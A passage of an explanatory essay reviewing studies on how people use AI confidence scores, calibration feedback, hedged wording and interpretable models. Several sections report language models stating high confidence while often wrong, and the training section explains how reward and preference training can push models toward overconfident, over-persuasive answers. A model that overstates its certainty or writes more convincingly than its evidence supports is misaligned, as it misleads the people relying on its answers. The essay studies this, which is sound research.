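People improved in every condition, even when high scores meant that the AI was probably wrong. But the design made the pattern unusually easy to find. To see why, it helps to put scores on the log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes log(p / (1 − p)). This is 0 for 50%, 2.2 for 90% and −2.2 for 10%. In the standard condition, the researchers drew the scores for right answers from a normal distribution around 1 on this scale, and those for wrong answers from one around −1, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that an answer is right are then the distance between the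 two averages, divided by the variance, times the log-odds of the score:

log-odds of being right = (2 / 0.25) × log-odds of the score = 8 × log-odds of the score

A calibrated AI would have a multiplier of 1, so the "standard" AI was also badly miscalibrated. It was right about 96% of the time when it displayed 60%, and about 4% of the time when it displayed 40%. The multiplier was the same in the other conditions. The overconfident AI was right about 26% of the time when it displayed 70%, and about 95% of the time when it displayed 80%.

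A participant in the standard condition could take every score at face value, accept everything above 50%, and be right 97% of the time without learning that a score of 60% corresponded to an actual frequency of 96%. People learned a cut-off, which they could locate from a few examples on either side without checking whether scores matched actual frequencies.

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a model that has two changing quantities. Baseline trust, b, is how far a person believes the AI regardless of its score. Sensitivity, w, is how much the score matters to them. If the AI's score is c, the person's belief v that it is right follows from

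log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

After each trial the person compares this belief with the outcome g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts both quantities in proportion to the error:

new b = b + α × (g − v)

new w = w + β × (g − v) × log(c / (1 − c))

The learning rates α and β differ from person to person, and each rate has one value for trials where the AI was right and another for trials where it was wrong.

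On average, people started with a baseline trust (b) of 0.60 and a sensitivity (w) of 0.69. A person with these values believes that an AI with a score of 90% has an 89% chance of being right. If the AI turns out to be wrong, baseline trust falls to 0.19 and sensitivity to 0.59, given the typical learning rates in the overconfident condition (0.46 for b and 0.05 for w). The next time the AI gives a score of 90%, the person believes it has an 82% chance of being right, seven points lower than before.

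By the last trial, baseline trust had fallen to −1.9 in the overconfident condition and risen to 2.5 in the underconfident one. Sensitivity was between 2.7 and 2.9 in both, and in the standard condition. These values put people's cut-offs at about 66% and 29%, not far from the best ones. But full knowledge of the AI would have meant a sensitivity of 8, so people seem to have treated the scores as much less decisive than they were. (The model can't distinguish a weak belief from careless answers, which would also lower w.)

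In the reversed condition, 44% of participants failed to exceed 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions. These participants had a final sensitivity of 0.01, so they had stopped treating a high score as a good sign but had not begun to treat it as a bad one. Those who did learn ended at −2.15, and when the AI was wrong, their sensitivity changed about 30 times as fast as the non-learners'. This difference doesn't explain why some people learned and others didn't, because the researchers had already sorted people by whether they learned.

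The participants had no view of their own about the dots, which is unusual for someone taking advice. An earlier experiment by the same researchers filled this gap. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had 110 people pick the commonest colour themselves, see an AI's answer and score, revise their choice, and then learn the truth, 100 times over. One colour really was commoner this time, and people alone were right on 55% of trials. Four of the AIs were 66% accurate but differed in discrimination, here the chance that a right answer had a higher score than a wrong one:

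| AI's accuracy | AI's discrimination (AUC) | People's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 78% |

The AI in the last row was no better than the people it advised, but it helped them more than a 66% accurate AI with an AUC of 0.89. People did not use all the information in the scores, since someone who always knew when the better of the two sharp AIs was right, and otherwise used their own judgment, would have reached about 84%.

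According to the theory in the same paper, users who learn from feedback how often each score turns out to be right can correct for poor calibration themselves. If answers scored 90% are right 70% of the time, they can read 90% as 70%. Their best possible accuracy therefore depends on their own ability, the AI's accuracy and its discrimination (how well its scores separate right answers from wrong ones), but not on its calibration. Feedback can't make the scores useful if the AI gives its right and wrong answers the same scores.

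### A run of confident errors

Feedback can also destroy trust quickly. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people bet up to 10 cents on whether an AI's answer to an invented question was right. In each of 60 rounds, they saw the AI's confidence score, placed their bet and learned the outcome. For some participants, the AI got questions 11 to 15 all wrong, with confidence scores between 70% and 100%, and then behaved as it had before.

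This "calibrated" AI was not calibrated either, even before its bad spell. It was right 70% of the time, but its average score was 57%. Its scores were spread evenly between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong, so any score above 55% meant the answer was right. As with the dots, people could do well by finding a cut-off, and those who saw no bad spell judged the AI's answers correctly 92% of the time.

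People who saw five confident errors later earned 4.0 cents per question, compared with just over 5 for people who saw none. Five right answers with very low confidence scores reduced bets less, though earnings still fell to 4.2 cents. Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors from zero to nine. After nine, people correctly judged whether the AI was right on only 72% of questions up to question 40, but on 84% after that, so they had largely relearned when it was right. Their bets barely recovered, rising from 5.6 to 5.8 cents, while people who had seen no errors bet 6.8.

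The researchers treat this caution as a loss, and it did cost the participants money. I hesitate to call it a mistake, because they had no way of knowing that the bad spell was over.

A calibrated model with scores of 85% would get five answers in a row wrong about once in 13,000 attempts, so anyone who saw it happen had good reason to think that something was broken and might break again. Large errors that occur together are easy to notice, which is why people reacted within five questions, whereas establishing a ten-point gap would take 137 outcomes.

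When the AI made its confident errors only on mathematics questions, or only on trivia, people's bets fell by 0.94 cents for that type of question and by 0.53 cents for the other type, even though its scores there were as reliable as before.

### Do better scores lead to better decisions?

In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) compared a neural network's original probabilities with recalibrated ones. In one experiment, 150 people saw 20 rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people played loan officers and rated how likely they would be to approve each of 20 loans, before and after seeing the model's prediction. Both groups learned the outcome each time. Recalibration cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, but it did not change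 people's trust or the correlation between their ratings and the model's predictions.

The trust result is unsurprising, since 20 outcomes are far too few to reveal gaps of that size. The correlation is a weak test of whether decisions changed, because it would stay the same if recalibration lowered every forecast by ten points and everyone cancelled less often as a result.

Another version of the model did raise the correlation between people's ratings and the predictions in both experiments. It drew on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's theory of choice under risk, in which people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. On the curve that Nizri and colleagues used, a stated 90% feels like about 79%. To compensate, they exaggerated the calibrated probabilities, displaying 80% as about 94% and 20% as about 13%. Closer agreement doesn't necessarily mean better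 decisions, and the rain task had no right answer to check decisions against.

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, did measure accuracy, and found that exaggeration can improve it. Their participants identified the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in online comments, or whether someone had a high income. The "AI" was the average answer of earlier participants, which was roughly calibrated. People ignored it about half the time. The researchers fitted a model of when people change their minds and used it to choose a new display rule:

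displayed log-odds = α × original log-odds + β

The rule applies to the answer the AI favours, so it changes the AI's confidence but not its answer. A positive β also sets a minimum displayed score, which is 73% when β = 1.

Fifty new people took part in each task, some with the original scores and some with the exaggerated ones. Exaggerating the scores raised final accuracy on nearly every task. In a repeat with British participants, it raised accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

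These results seem to contradict the photograph experiment by Li and colleagues, in which overconfidence reduced the benefit of advice. One difference is the size of the AI's lead over people. On paintings, the AI was right 90% of the time and people alone 64%. If their errors were independent, the AI was right in 84% of disagreements, so almost anything that made people switch to its answer more often would have helped. The corresponding figure for sarcasm is 57%, and the gains there were smaller. In the photograph experiment, the AI was 70% accurate and people 65%. On the same assumption, the AI was right in only 56% of the disagreements where one of them was right, so people had little to gain from switching more often. The small lead doesn't explain why the extra switching did harm, though. It did harm because nearly all of it was towards wrong answers.

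Vodrahalli and colleagues told people the AI's overall accuracy but gave no feedback on single questions, so nobody could tell when it was confidently wrong. They acknowledge that exaggerating the AI's confidence can mislead users and don't recommend it for practical use. The betting experiment suggests that if people did see the outcomes, a few confident errors could reduce their trust in the model by more than the exaggeration had increased it.

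Well-calibrated confidence scores don't guarantee better decisions either. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, had 72 people predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After checking that the model was well calibrated, they showed its confidence as a frequency ("correct N times out of 10"). People trusted the model more when its confidence was higher, but their final predictions were no more accurate than without the scores. The researchers think this is because knowing when to doubt a model helps only people who have knowledge the model lacks.

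How closely a person's own confidence agrees with the model's also matters. In Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's card game, 703 people guessed the colour of a card after seeing part of the pile, then saw an AI's probability and could change their guess. Three groups had the same perfectly calibrated AI, but the researchers biased the visible cards so that players' confidence matched the AI's more closely in two groups than in the third. Among players whose first guess was not the best one, those in the two better-matched groups corrected it at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the third.

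Most of these participants were members of the public doing short online tasks, and professionals may behave differently. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites work by Tschandl and colleagues (2020) in which medical diagnoses were more accurate with an AI that gave confidence scores than with one that didn't. That result supports showing scores, but it doesn't show whether doctors would notice if the scores were wrong. In the paper's own question-answering experiment, confidence poorly predicted whether people switched to the AI's answer, while the quality of the AI's explanation made a substantial difference.

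### What feedback explains

Feedback is the obvious reason people adapted to the AI in the dots experiment and noticed nothing in the first photograph experiment. But the errors also differed in size. The photograph scores were off by ten points on average, whereas people could almost infer the answer from the dots scores. A fair test of whether people can judge calibration would show them several hundred outcomes from a model with a modest gap between confidence and accuracy, and none of these experiments did. Neither the recognition rates of 26% and 29% nor the 87% accuracy with the overconfident AI therefore shows how well people would do under those conditions.

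A prior belief that confidence goes with competence may also have outweighed the evidence in two experiments, though neither tested this directly. In one, some people never learned to interpret the reversed scores, even though they saw the same kind of outcomes as those who did. In the other, people who read that an AI was better than its scores suggested trusted it less.

Feedback is also slower and less complete at work than in a laboratory. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when outcomes arrive late or not at all. A bank never finds out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid, and a doctor who treats a high-risk patient may prevent the event the model predicted. Such users see scores every day but only some of the outcomes, so their situation is more like that of the people with the photographs than that of the people with the dots.

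## What do people go by when a model gives no score?

Most people who use a language model see only its text, seldom with a probability, and often never find out whether an answer was right. They have to judge an answer by its wording, its length and what they already think of AI. People respond strongly to these cues, but in ordinary answers the cues have little to do with correctness.

### What an explanation gives away

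Steyvers and colleagues measured how much of a language model's own uncertainty its readers pick up. A language model writes by computing a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. On multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the probabilities of the letters A to D, rescaled them to add up to one, and used the probability of the chosen letter as the model's internal confidence. On trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Then 301 people each saw 40 questions with the model's answers, but not these probabilities, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

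The researchers compare people's estimates with the model's internal confidence in two ways. The calibration gap is how much higher the expected calibration error (ECE) is for people's estimates than for the model's confidence. The discrimination gap is how much lower the AUC is for people's estimates, where AUC measures how well right answers are separated from wrong ones. When people read the models' default explanations, their AUC was 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models and 0.5 for guessing. People who thought they knew a subject well did no better than the rest.

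People also overestimated the models' accuracy, but the choice of questions probably exaggerated this. The researchers picked questions spread about evenly across the models' levels of internal confidence, so hard ones were overrepresented and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Anyone who expected the accuracy they were used to would have guessed too high. General optimism can't explain the discrimination gap, because adding ten points to every estimate wouldn't change the AUC.

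In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever their internal confidence. They also varied the length. With GPT-3.5, a long explanation had about 115 words, a short one 34, and a bare statement of the answer and its certainty 9. People believed "sure" more than "somewhat sure", and "somewhat sure" more than "not sure". They also believed long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than bare statements. The extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones: their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements. (Both figures are low partly because the stated certainty was unrelated to the model's real confidence.)

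Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence. They set two cut-offs on that confidence, assigned "not sure" below the lower one and "sure" above the higher one, and kept only the judgments in which a person had happened to see the matching phrase. Both gaps narrowed for all three models. Nobody in the study used a model whose wording consistently matched its confidence, and people might give such a model's hedges more attention, or less. Still, the result suggests that people understand expressions of doubt well enough, and that default explanations don't give them the expressions of doubt they need.

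Matching the wording didn't improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They had chosen the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't much help people who don't have a better one, as Zhang and colleagues also found with numerical scores.

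This study used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, which are several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes and may write differently, so both gaps could now be larger or smaller.

A detailed answer can also keep people from noticing what it leaves out. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), 200 people planned events such as a camping trip and could consult a plan written by ChatGPT. The researchers had deleted one key step from each ChatGPT plan. People who consulted the AI wrote more detailed plans, but failed to check its output thoroughly and missed key information. In a second study of 300 people, the researchers chose at random who saw the AI's plan. Seeing it raised people's confidence both in the AI and in themselves.

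### The same behaviour under a different label

Even without any text to go by, people expect an AI to be more confident than a person. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments on this, with 52 to 113 participants each. In the first, participants watched another person and a robot decide which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern. After each choice, they rated how confident the other person or the robot had seemed, from 0 to 100. In fact, the same procedure generated both sets of choices and response times from the records of earlier human participants.

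Later experiments changed the setting:

| What people watched | Rating of the AI | Rating of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the pattern, with human timing | 54.2 | 45.7 |
| Finding the pattern, with fast, even timing | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| The same, but with a "computer algorithm" and no pictures | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| Choosing the country with the larger or smaller population | 63.2 | 59.1 |
| Naming the emotion on a face | 69.9 | 70.3 |

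The label alone made a difference of 4 to 12 points in the first four rows. It also affected behaviour in a further experiment, where people made the visual choice themselves, saw advice and could then change their minds. When the advice disagreed with their choice, the odds of switching were about four times as high if it came from an algorithm as if it came from a person, although both were equally accurate.

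The ratings were not blind to behaviour. In the first experiment people gave higher ratings when the choice was right (55 against 45), and they took quick responses as a sign of confidence. Response time affected ratings of the robot about a quarter more strongly than ratings of the person. This is a sensible way to read people, who tend to hesitate when they are unsure. Danny Oppenheimer, a psychologist whom Bittel quotes in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a Carnegie Mellon University news story, makes the point that a furrowed brow or a slow answer reveals a person's doubt, and that an AI offers fewer such cues. A chatbot's delay may depend on how busy its servers are, so anyone who reads it as hesitation could be misled. (None of the seven experiments used a chatbot.)

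Colombatto and Fleming think the difference comes from prior beliefs about what machines are good at. Three results support this explanation. The difference was largest at the start of each block of trials and shrank as people watched. On emotions, where people may not expect a machine to excel, there was no significant difference overall, though people gave a slightly higher rating to whichever they had watched second. The last experiment manipulated beliefs directly by first showing people one algorithm that got 79% of choices right and another that got 54%, with feedback. Both then got 65% right, without feedback, but people still rated the formerly better one as more confident, by 58.9 to 55.1.

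That is less than four points from a 25-point difference in observed accuracy. For beliefs about accuracy alone to explain the 12-point difference in the second experiment, people would have to think robots are enormously better than humans at spotting stripes. Perhaps they do, but they may also assume a robot is certain for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The researchers claim only that prior beliefs are part of the cause. They planned these experiments between December 2022 and September 2024, and people's expectations of AI may have changed since.

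### What happens when a confident adviser is wrong

Psychologists studied how people respond to confidence in human advisers long before chatbots. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) showed students the forecasts of two fictional financial advisers, who gave the probability that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They thought he knew more, and in the third experiment they also credited him with more correct forecasts. Price and Stone call this the confidence heuristic, in which people assume that a more confident adviser is more knowledgeable and accurate.

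Confidence can make people less credible once they are found to have made a mistake. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) had people judge two witnesses to a car accident. According to *The Psychologist*, people at first believed the confident witness more, but believed the unconfident one more after learning that both had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude from two later experiments that people treat confidence as a valid cue only until they see evidence of how well it matches accuracy. Children may need longer to learn this. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited informants whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, but five- and six-year-olds did not.

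In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) reconciled the two sets of findings by varying how easily people could check an adviser's accuracy. In their second study, 377 people, nearly all students, guessed the weights of five strangers from photographs of their heads and shoulders. After each guess they saw the adviser's estimate and could revise their own. The adviser's confidence averaged either 95% or 30%, and the adviser was right all five times or wrong all five times. Some people learned after each photograph how far off the adviser had been, some never learned, and some could find out by giving up a ticket in a prize lottery.

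The figures below are the average weight of advice, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (adopted):

| Feedback on the adviser | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For the price of a ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Without feedback, people followed confident advisers, and accurate advisers had no more influence than inaccurate ones. With free feedback, accurate advisers had more influence, and the remaining difference in influence between confident and unsure advisers could be due to chance. People also rated advisers who were confident and wrong as less credible than those who were unsure and wrong (2.4 against 3.0 out of 5).

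The middle row is probably closest to ordinary use of a chatbot, where checking is possible but takes time. An adviser's confidence made people less likely to check. Of those with a confident adviser, 35% bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one. Overconfidence can therefore go undetected because it discourages people from checking.

Seeing an adviser's errors reduced the adviser's influence only partly. In Sah and colleagues' first study, people who had seen an adviser miss five times in a row still moved their own estimates about halfway towards the adviser's next ones. They had some reason to, since the researchers had told them that the adviser saw full-body photographs.

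The mismatch here was extreme, like the run of confident errors in the betting experiment, so the results don't show that people would notice a smaller one, such as an adviser who claims to be right 88% of the time but is right 79% of the time.

*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who think reflectively see moderately confident forecasters as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation itself seems very predictable. Forecasters also seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. Reflective people may be suspicious of a chatbot that sounds equally sure of everything.

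### Stated confidence in current models

A user can ask a chatbot how sure it is, but whether this helps depends on the model and the task. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time.

Users can't correct for this by subtracting nine points, because the models are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. One set of questions gave a person's sex and current age and asked the models to guess the person's age at death. The models also stated the probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the true probabilities from American life tables. For the one-year margin, the models' confidence averaged 34%, while the true probability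 was under 10%. For the 20-year margin, they were underconfident, at 81% against 92%. People show the same pattern, and Michael and colleagues suggest it has the same cause, which is that confidence falls as questions get harder, but by less than accuracy does.

Models that reason at length before answering did much better on this task. Their ECE averaged 0.037, compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models, and their stated confidence correlated with the true probability at 0.94, compared with 0.48. The two groups also differed in size and age, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

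ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, found equally wide differences among 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some questions were nearly impossible to answer from knowledge, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The best Brier score was 0.103, which Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro shared. A guesser who gives every answer a confidence of 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models in the test but a small one.

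As with the Shanghai readmission model, the fair comparison is with a constant forecast, in this case one that gives the model's overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 82.7% of questions, so the constant forecast would score 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143. The model's stated confidence removed about 28% of that error. The one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, was right on 70.5% and scored 0.105. By the same calculation, the volunteer's confidence removed about half of the error. One person can't represent people in general, but the result is a reason not to treat the model's slightly better score as evidence that its confidence is a better guide to whether its answers are right.

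More recent models still differ in how closely their confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six of them 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. When the models had only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave every answer a confidence of at least 90%. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, and 83% of its answers were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave 97 of its 123 answers a confidence of at least 90%. Its confidence in those 97 averaged 94.5%, and 95% of them were right. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol's answers with at least 90% confidence averaged 98% confidence, and 81% were right. Fable 5's averaged 94%, and 89% were right.

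A user could therefore learn almost nothing from asking GPT-5.6-sol how confident it was, since it stated the same confidence for nearly every answer. The rare exceptions may be worth heeding. With the irrelevant documents mixed in, it stated less than 90% confidence in five answers, and only one of them was right. The study is small, and its author works for a company that builds on this kind of audit. Its automatic grader also marked some right answers wrong, which makes the models look more overconfident than they were. Across all six models, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80% or more, but a provisional regrading cut that share to about 50%.

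A model that is well calibrated on one task may be poorly calibrated on another. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six leading models could work out an author's age from a piece of writing. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to being right or higher when the model was wrong. Average confidence varied widely between models, so the stated confidence depended mostly on which model was used.

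How a model is asked also affects the confidence it gives. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) warns that a confidence threshold chosen under one prompt may not hold under another. A business that has a person review every answer below 80% confidence, for example, would have to retest that cut-off whenever it rewrote the prompt. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models also give an answer higher confidence when the conversation presents it as their own than when it presents the same answer as the user's, and the extra confidence makes their calibration worse. The paper recommends pasting the answer into a new message, as if the user had written it, and asking about it there.

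A model's wording is even less informative when the model hasn't been asked how confident it is. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models used hedging words such as "possibly" rarely and inconsistently. In one study it describes, models' stated confidence in their explanations averaged 94%, regardless of the explanations' quality.

*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that when models judge whether a text is faithful to its source, the verdicts of newer models such as GPT-5.2 are more consistent with their stated confidence than those of GPT-4.1 and its contemporaries. But a model can be consistent in this sense and still be wrong more often than its confidence implies.

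### How training changes confidence

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then adjust it with rewards, for example for answers that people prefer or that are correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites Xie and colleagues (2026), who found that training on example text tends to produce calibrated confidence, while training on rewards tends to produce overconfidence.

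A small calculation suggests why. Suppose that in a certain kind of context, answer A is right 70% of the time and B is right otherwise, and the model gives A with probability p. Prediction training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever came next, so the average penalty is

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

This is smallest when p = 0.7, the true frequency. Now suppose that the model instead earns 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. Its average reward is

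0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

This keeps rising until p = 1, so the reward pushes the model to choose A every time, and the probability no longer indicates how often A is right.

Steyvers and colleagues point out that people prefer long, detailed explanations, so training a model on human preferences may teach it to write more convincingly than it should. They also suggest that once a model has given an answer, it continues with whatever text best fits that answer, which could have the same effect. Models are more confident in answers presented as their own, which is consistent with this second explanation but doesn't prove it.

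Developers train reasoning models heavily with rewards, yet in Michael and colleagues' tests these models' stated confidence was better calibrated than that of the other models. But stated confidence differs from internal probability, and the calculation above concerns only internal probability. Michael and colleagues found that internal probabilities are hard to interpret once a model reasons in writing. If the reasoning ends with "the answer should be C", the letter C is almost certain to come next, however shaky the reasoning was. So the method that revealed so much unspoken uncertainty in GPT-3.5 can't simply be repeated on reasoning models.

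Developers can also reward calibration directly. Suppose the model gives a confidence c in answer A, which has a 70% chance of being right, and is penalized by the Brier score, which is (1 − c)² if A is right and c² if it is wrong. The average penalty is 0.7(1 − c)² + 0.3c², which is 0.30 at c = 1 and reaches its minimum of 0.21 at c = 0.7. The model therefore gets the lowest average penalty when its confidence matches its chance of being right, at least on the kinds of question the training covers.

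*Consistent but Miscalibrated* describes Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a method by Eikema and colleagues (2025) that trains a model further so that the hedges in its wording match its uncertainty. The training improved the hedges. This would give readers the cue that default explanations lack. It would also make many answers sound less sure, and if users choose between chatbots as Price and Stone's students chose between advisers, some would prefer a chatbot that never hedges.

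## Do people understand, trust and correct a simpler model better?

A person who can read a model can judge it by which facts it uses and how much each one counts, as well as by its confidence score or tone. Experiments show that people predict the output of a small, visible model better than that of a hidden one. But they are no more likely to follow the visible model's advice, and sometimes they are less likely to. Whether they catch more of its errors seems to depend on whether the display gives them something they can check.

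### One set of predictions, four displays

The largest test is the series of apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which 3,800 people estimated prices with the help of a model that had two or eight inputs and visible or hidden weights. With two inputs, it priced a New York apartment as

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

so one bathroom and 788 square feet came to $878,000. To make the eight-input version, the researchers kept these three numbers and added weights for six more facts, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Both versions explained 82% of the variation in prices. The researchers rounded predictions to the nearest $100,000 and chose apartments on which the two versions then agreed, so everyone got the same advice (with one exception, described below). Everyone also saw all eight facts about each apartment,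 whichever version they had.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups, one without a model. They practised on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. They then saw twelve more without learning the prices. For each of these, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

The guess shows how well someone can simulate the model, and the gap between their own estimate and the model's prediction shows how closely they follow it. The model was more accurate than the participants on the first ten apartments, so following it closely would improve their estimates. The last two had odd layouts that made the model's prediction far too high, and participants needed to depart from it to estimate well. A second experiment repeated this with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth, closer to those in the rest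 of the country, and the results were much the same.

### Predicting what the model will say

In both experiments, people who could see the two-input model's weights guessed its predictions most accurately. People who could see all eight weights of the larger model made the worst guesses, worse even than people who saw no weights.

In a pilot for a later experiment, people estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction. Those with the visible two-input model gave first estimates closer to its prediction. The researchers suspect that people had learned from earlier examples how much a bathroom adds to the price and used that in their own estimates.

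A text model can be transparent and still be far too large for a person to simulate. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested a model that gives each word in a hotel review a weight and adds up the weights to classify the review as fake or genuine. The model was 88% accurate. During practice, some participants saw the influential words highlighted. On new reviews without highlights, they guessed the model's prediction correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for people who had never seen highlights and 50% for random guessing.

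The same people also tried to edit each review to change the model's verdict. While they could see the highlights, they succeeded on 37% of reviews, compared with 8% for people without highlights. On new reviews without highlights, the success rates were almost equal (16% and 15%), but people who had practised with highlights lowered the model's confidence by an average of 8.9 points, compared with 5.9 for those who had not. They had apparently learned that certain words mattered but still could not tell how the model would judge a whole review.

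### Following its advice

In the apartment experiments, people who could see how a two-input model worked did not follow its predictions more closely than people using an eight-input model whose workings were hidden. People would have been more accurate if they had copied either model. Those who could see how the eight-input model worked strayed furthest from its predictions and made the largest errors, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

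The third experiment, with 1,000 people, used the weight of advice to measure how far participants moved their estimates toward the model's predictions. They estimated all twelve prices before they knew that a model existed, then saw its predictions and revised their estimates. The weight they gave the visible two-input model did not differ significantly from the weight they gave the hidden eight-input one. Calling the hidden model a "human expert" made no significant difference either.

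In other experiments, seeing how a simple method worked made people follow it less. Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), in *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, surveyed 450 operations management students, and 94.9% wanted to know the procedure behind an algorithm's advice. The same students then used an algorithm to decide which spare parts to stock, and those who received an explanation of it followed it less often than those who did not.

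For their main experiment, the researchers had 509 people forecast demand for ten products from charts of past demand. After a first forecast, participants saw an algorithm's forecast and could revise their own. The numbers were the same for everyone, but the description of the algorithm differed:

| What people learned about the algorithm | How well they understood it (1–7) | Weight of advice | Average error (units) |
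|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.7 | 49% | 111 |
| It averages the last ten periods | 6.4 | 36% | 135 |
| It is a neural network, with its calculations | 4.6 | 56% | 107 |

The algorithm's average error was 66 units, so everyone would have made better forecasts by following it more. People understood the average best, but they followed it least and made the worst forecasts. Those who learned about the neural network followed it slightly more than people who knew nothing about the algorithm, but their forecasts were not significantly better.

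The students' answers show that they wanted an explanation, not necessarily a simple method. In the main experiment, people who learned that the advice was an average tended to rate the method as too simple (3.0 on a scale where 4 means appropriate). Those who learned about the neural network rated it as slightly too complex (4.6). People gave less weight to a method's advice the less adequate the method seemed, but they did not discount advice because the method seemed too complex.

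*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) describes a field experiment with a similar result among professionals at Tapestry, which owns the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade. Tapestry's employees decide how many of each product to send to each store. For half of these decisions, they received a recommendation from a weighted average of the past three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendation came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays. The two methods performed about equally well, but employees accepted the machine-learning model's recommendations more often and got better results with it.

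Interviews suggested that when the average gave a surprising recommendation, employees made up a story about what had gone wrong and overruled it. DeStefano and colleagues call this overconfident troubleshooting, because the employees thought they understood the causes better than they did. According to Brown's article from MIT's business school, *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, overruling the average led to more empty shelves and lower revenue. But the employees also knew that colleagues had helped to develop and test the machine-learning model. The researchers think this endorsement and the model's opacity worked together, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

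In the forecasting and fashion experiments, the simple method was an average of past figures. Anyone can take an average, so people may have felt free to improve on it. Few people could have come up with the apartment formula themselves, which may be why seeing it did not put them off in the same way.

Explanations look more beneficial when studies measure how much people say they trust a system. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable an AI system is and how much its users trust it. This correlation doesn't show whether people who trust a system more also follow it more, or whether they are right to. Even the effect on reported trust is unreliable. In the first apartment experiment, people reported more confidence in the visible two-input model, by a quarter of a point on a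 five-point scale. In the second, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

### Catching its mistakes

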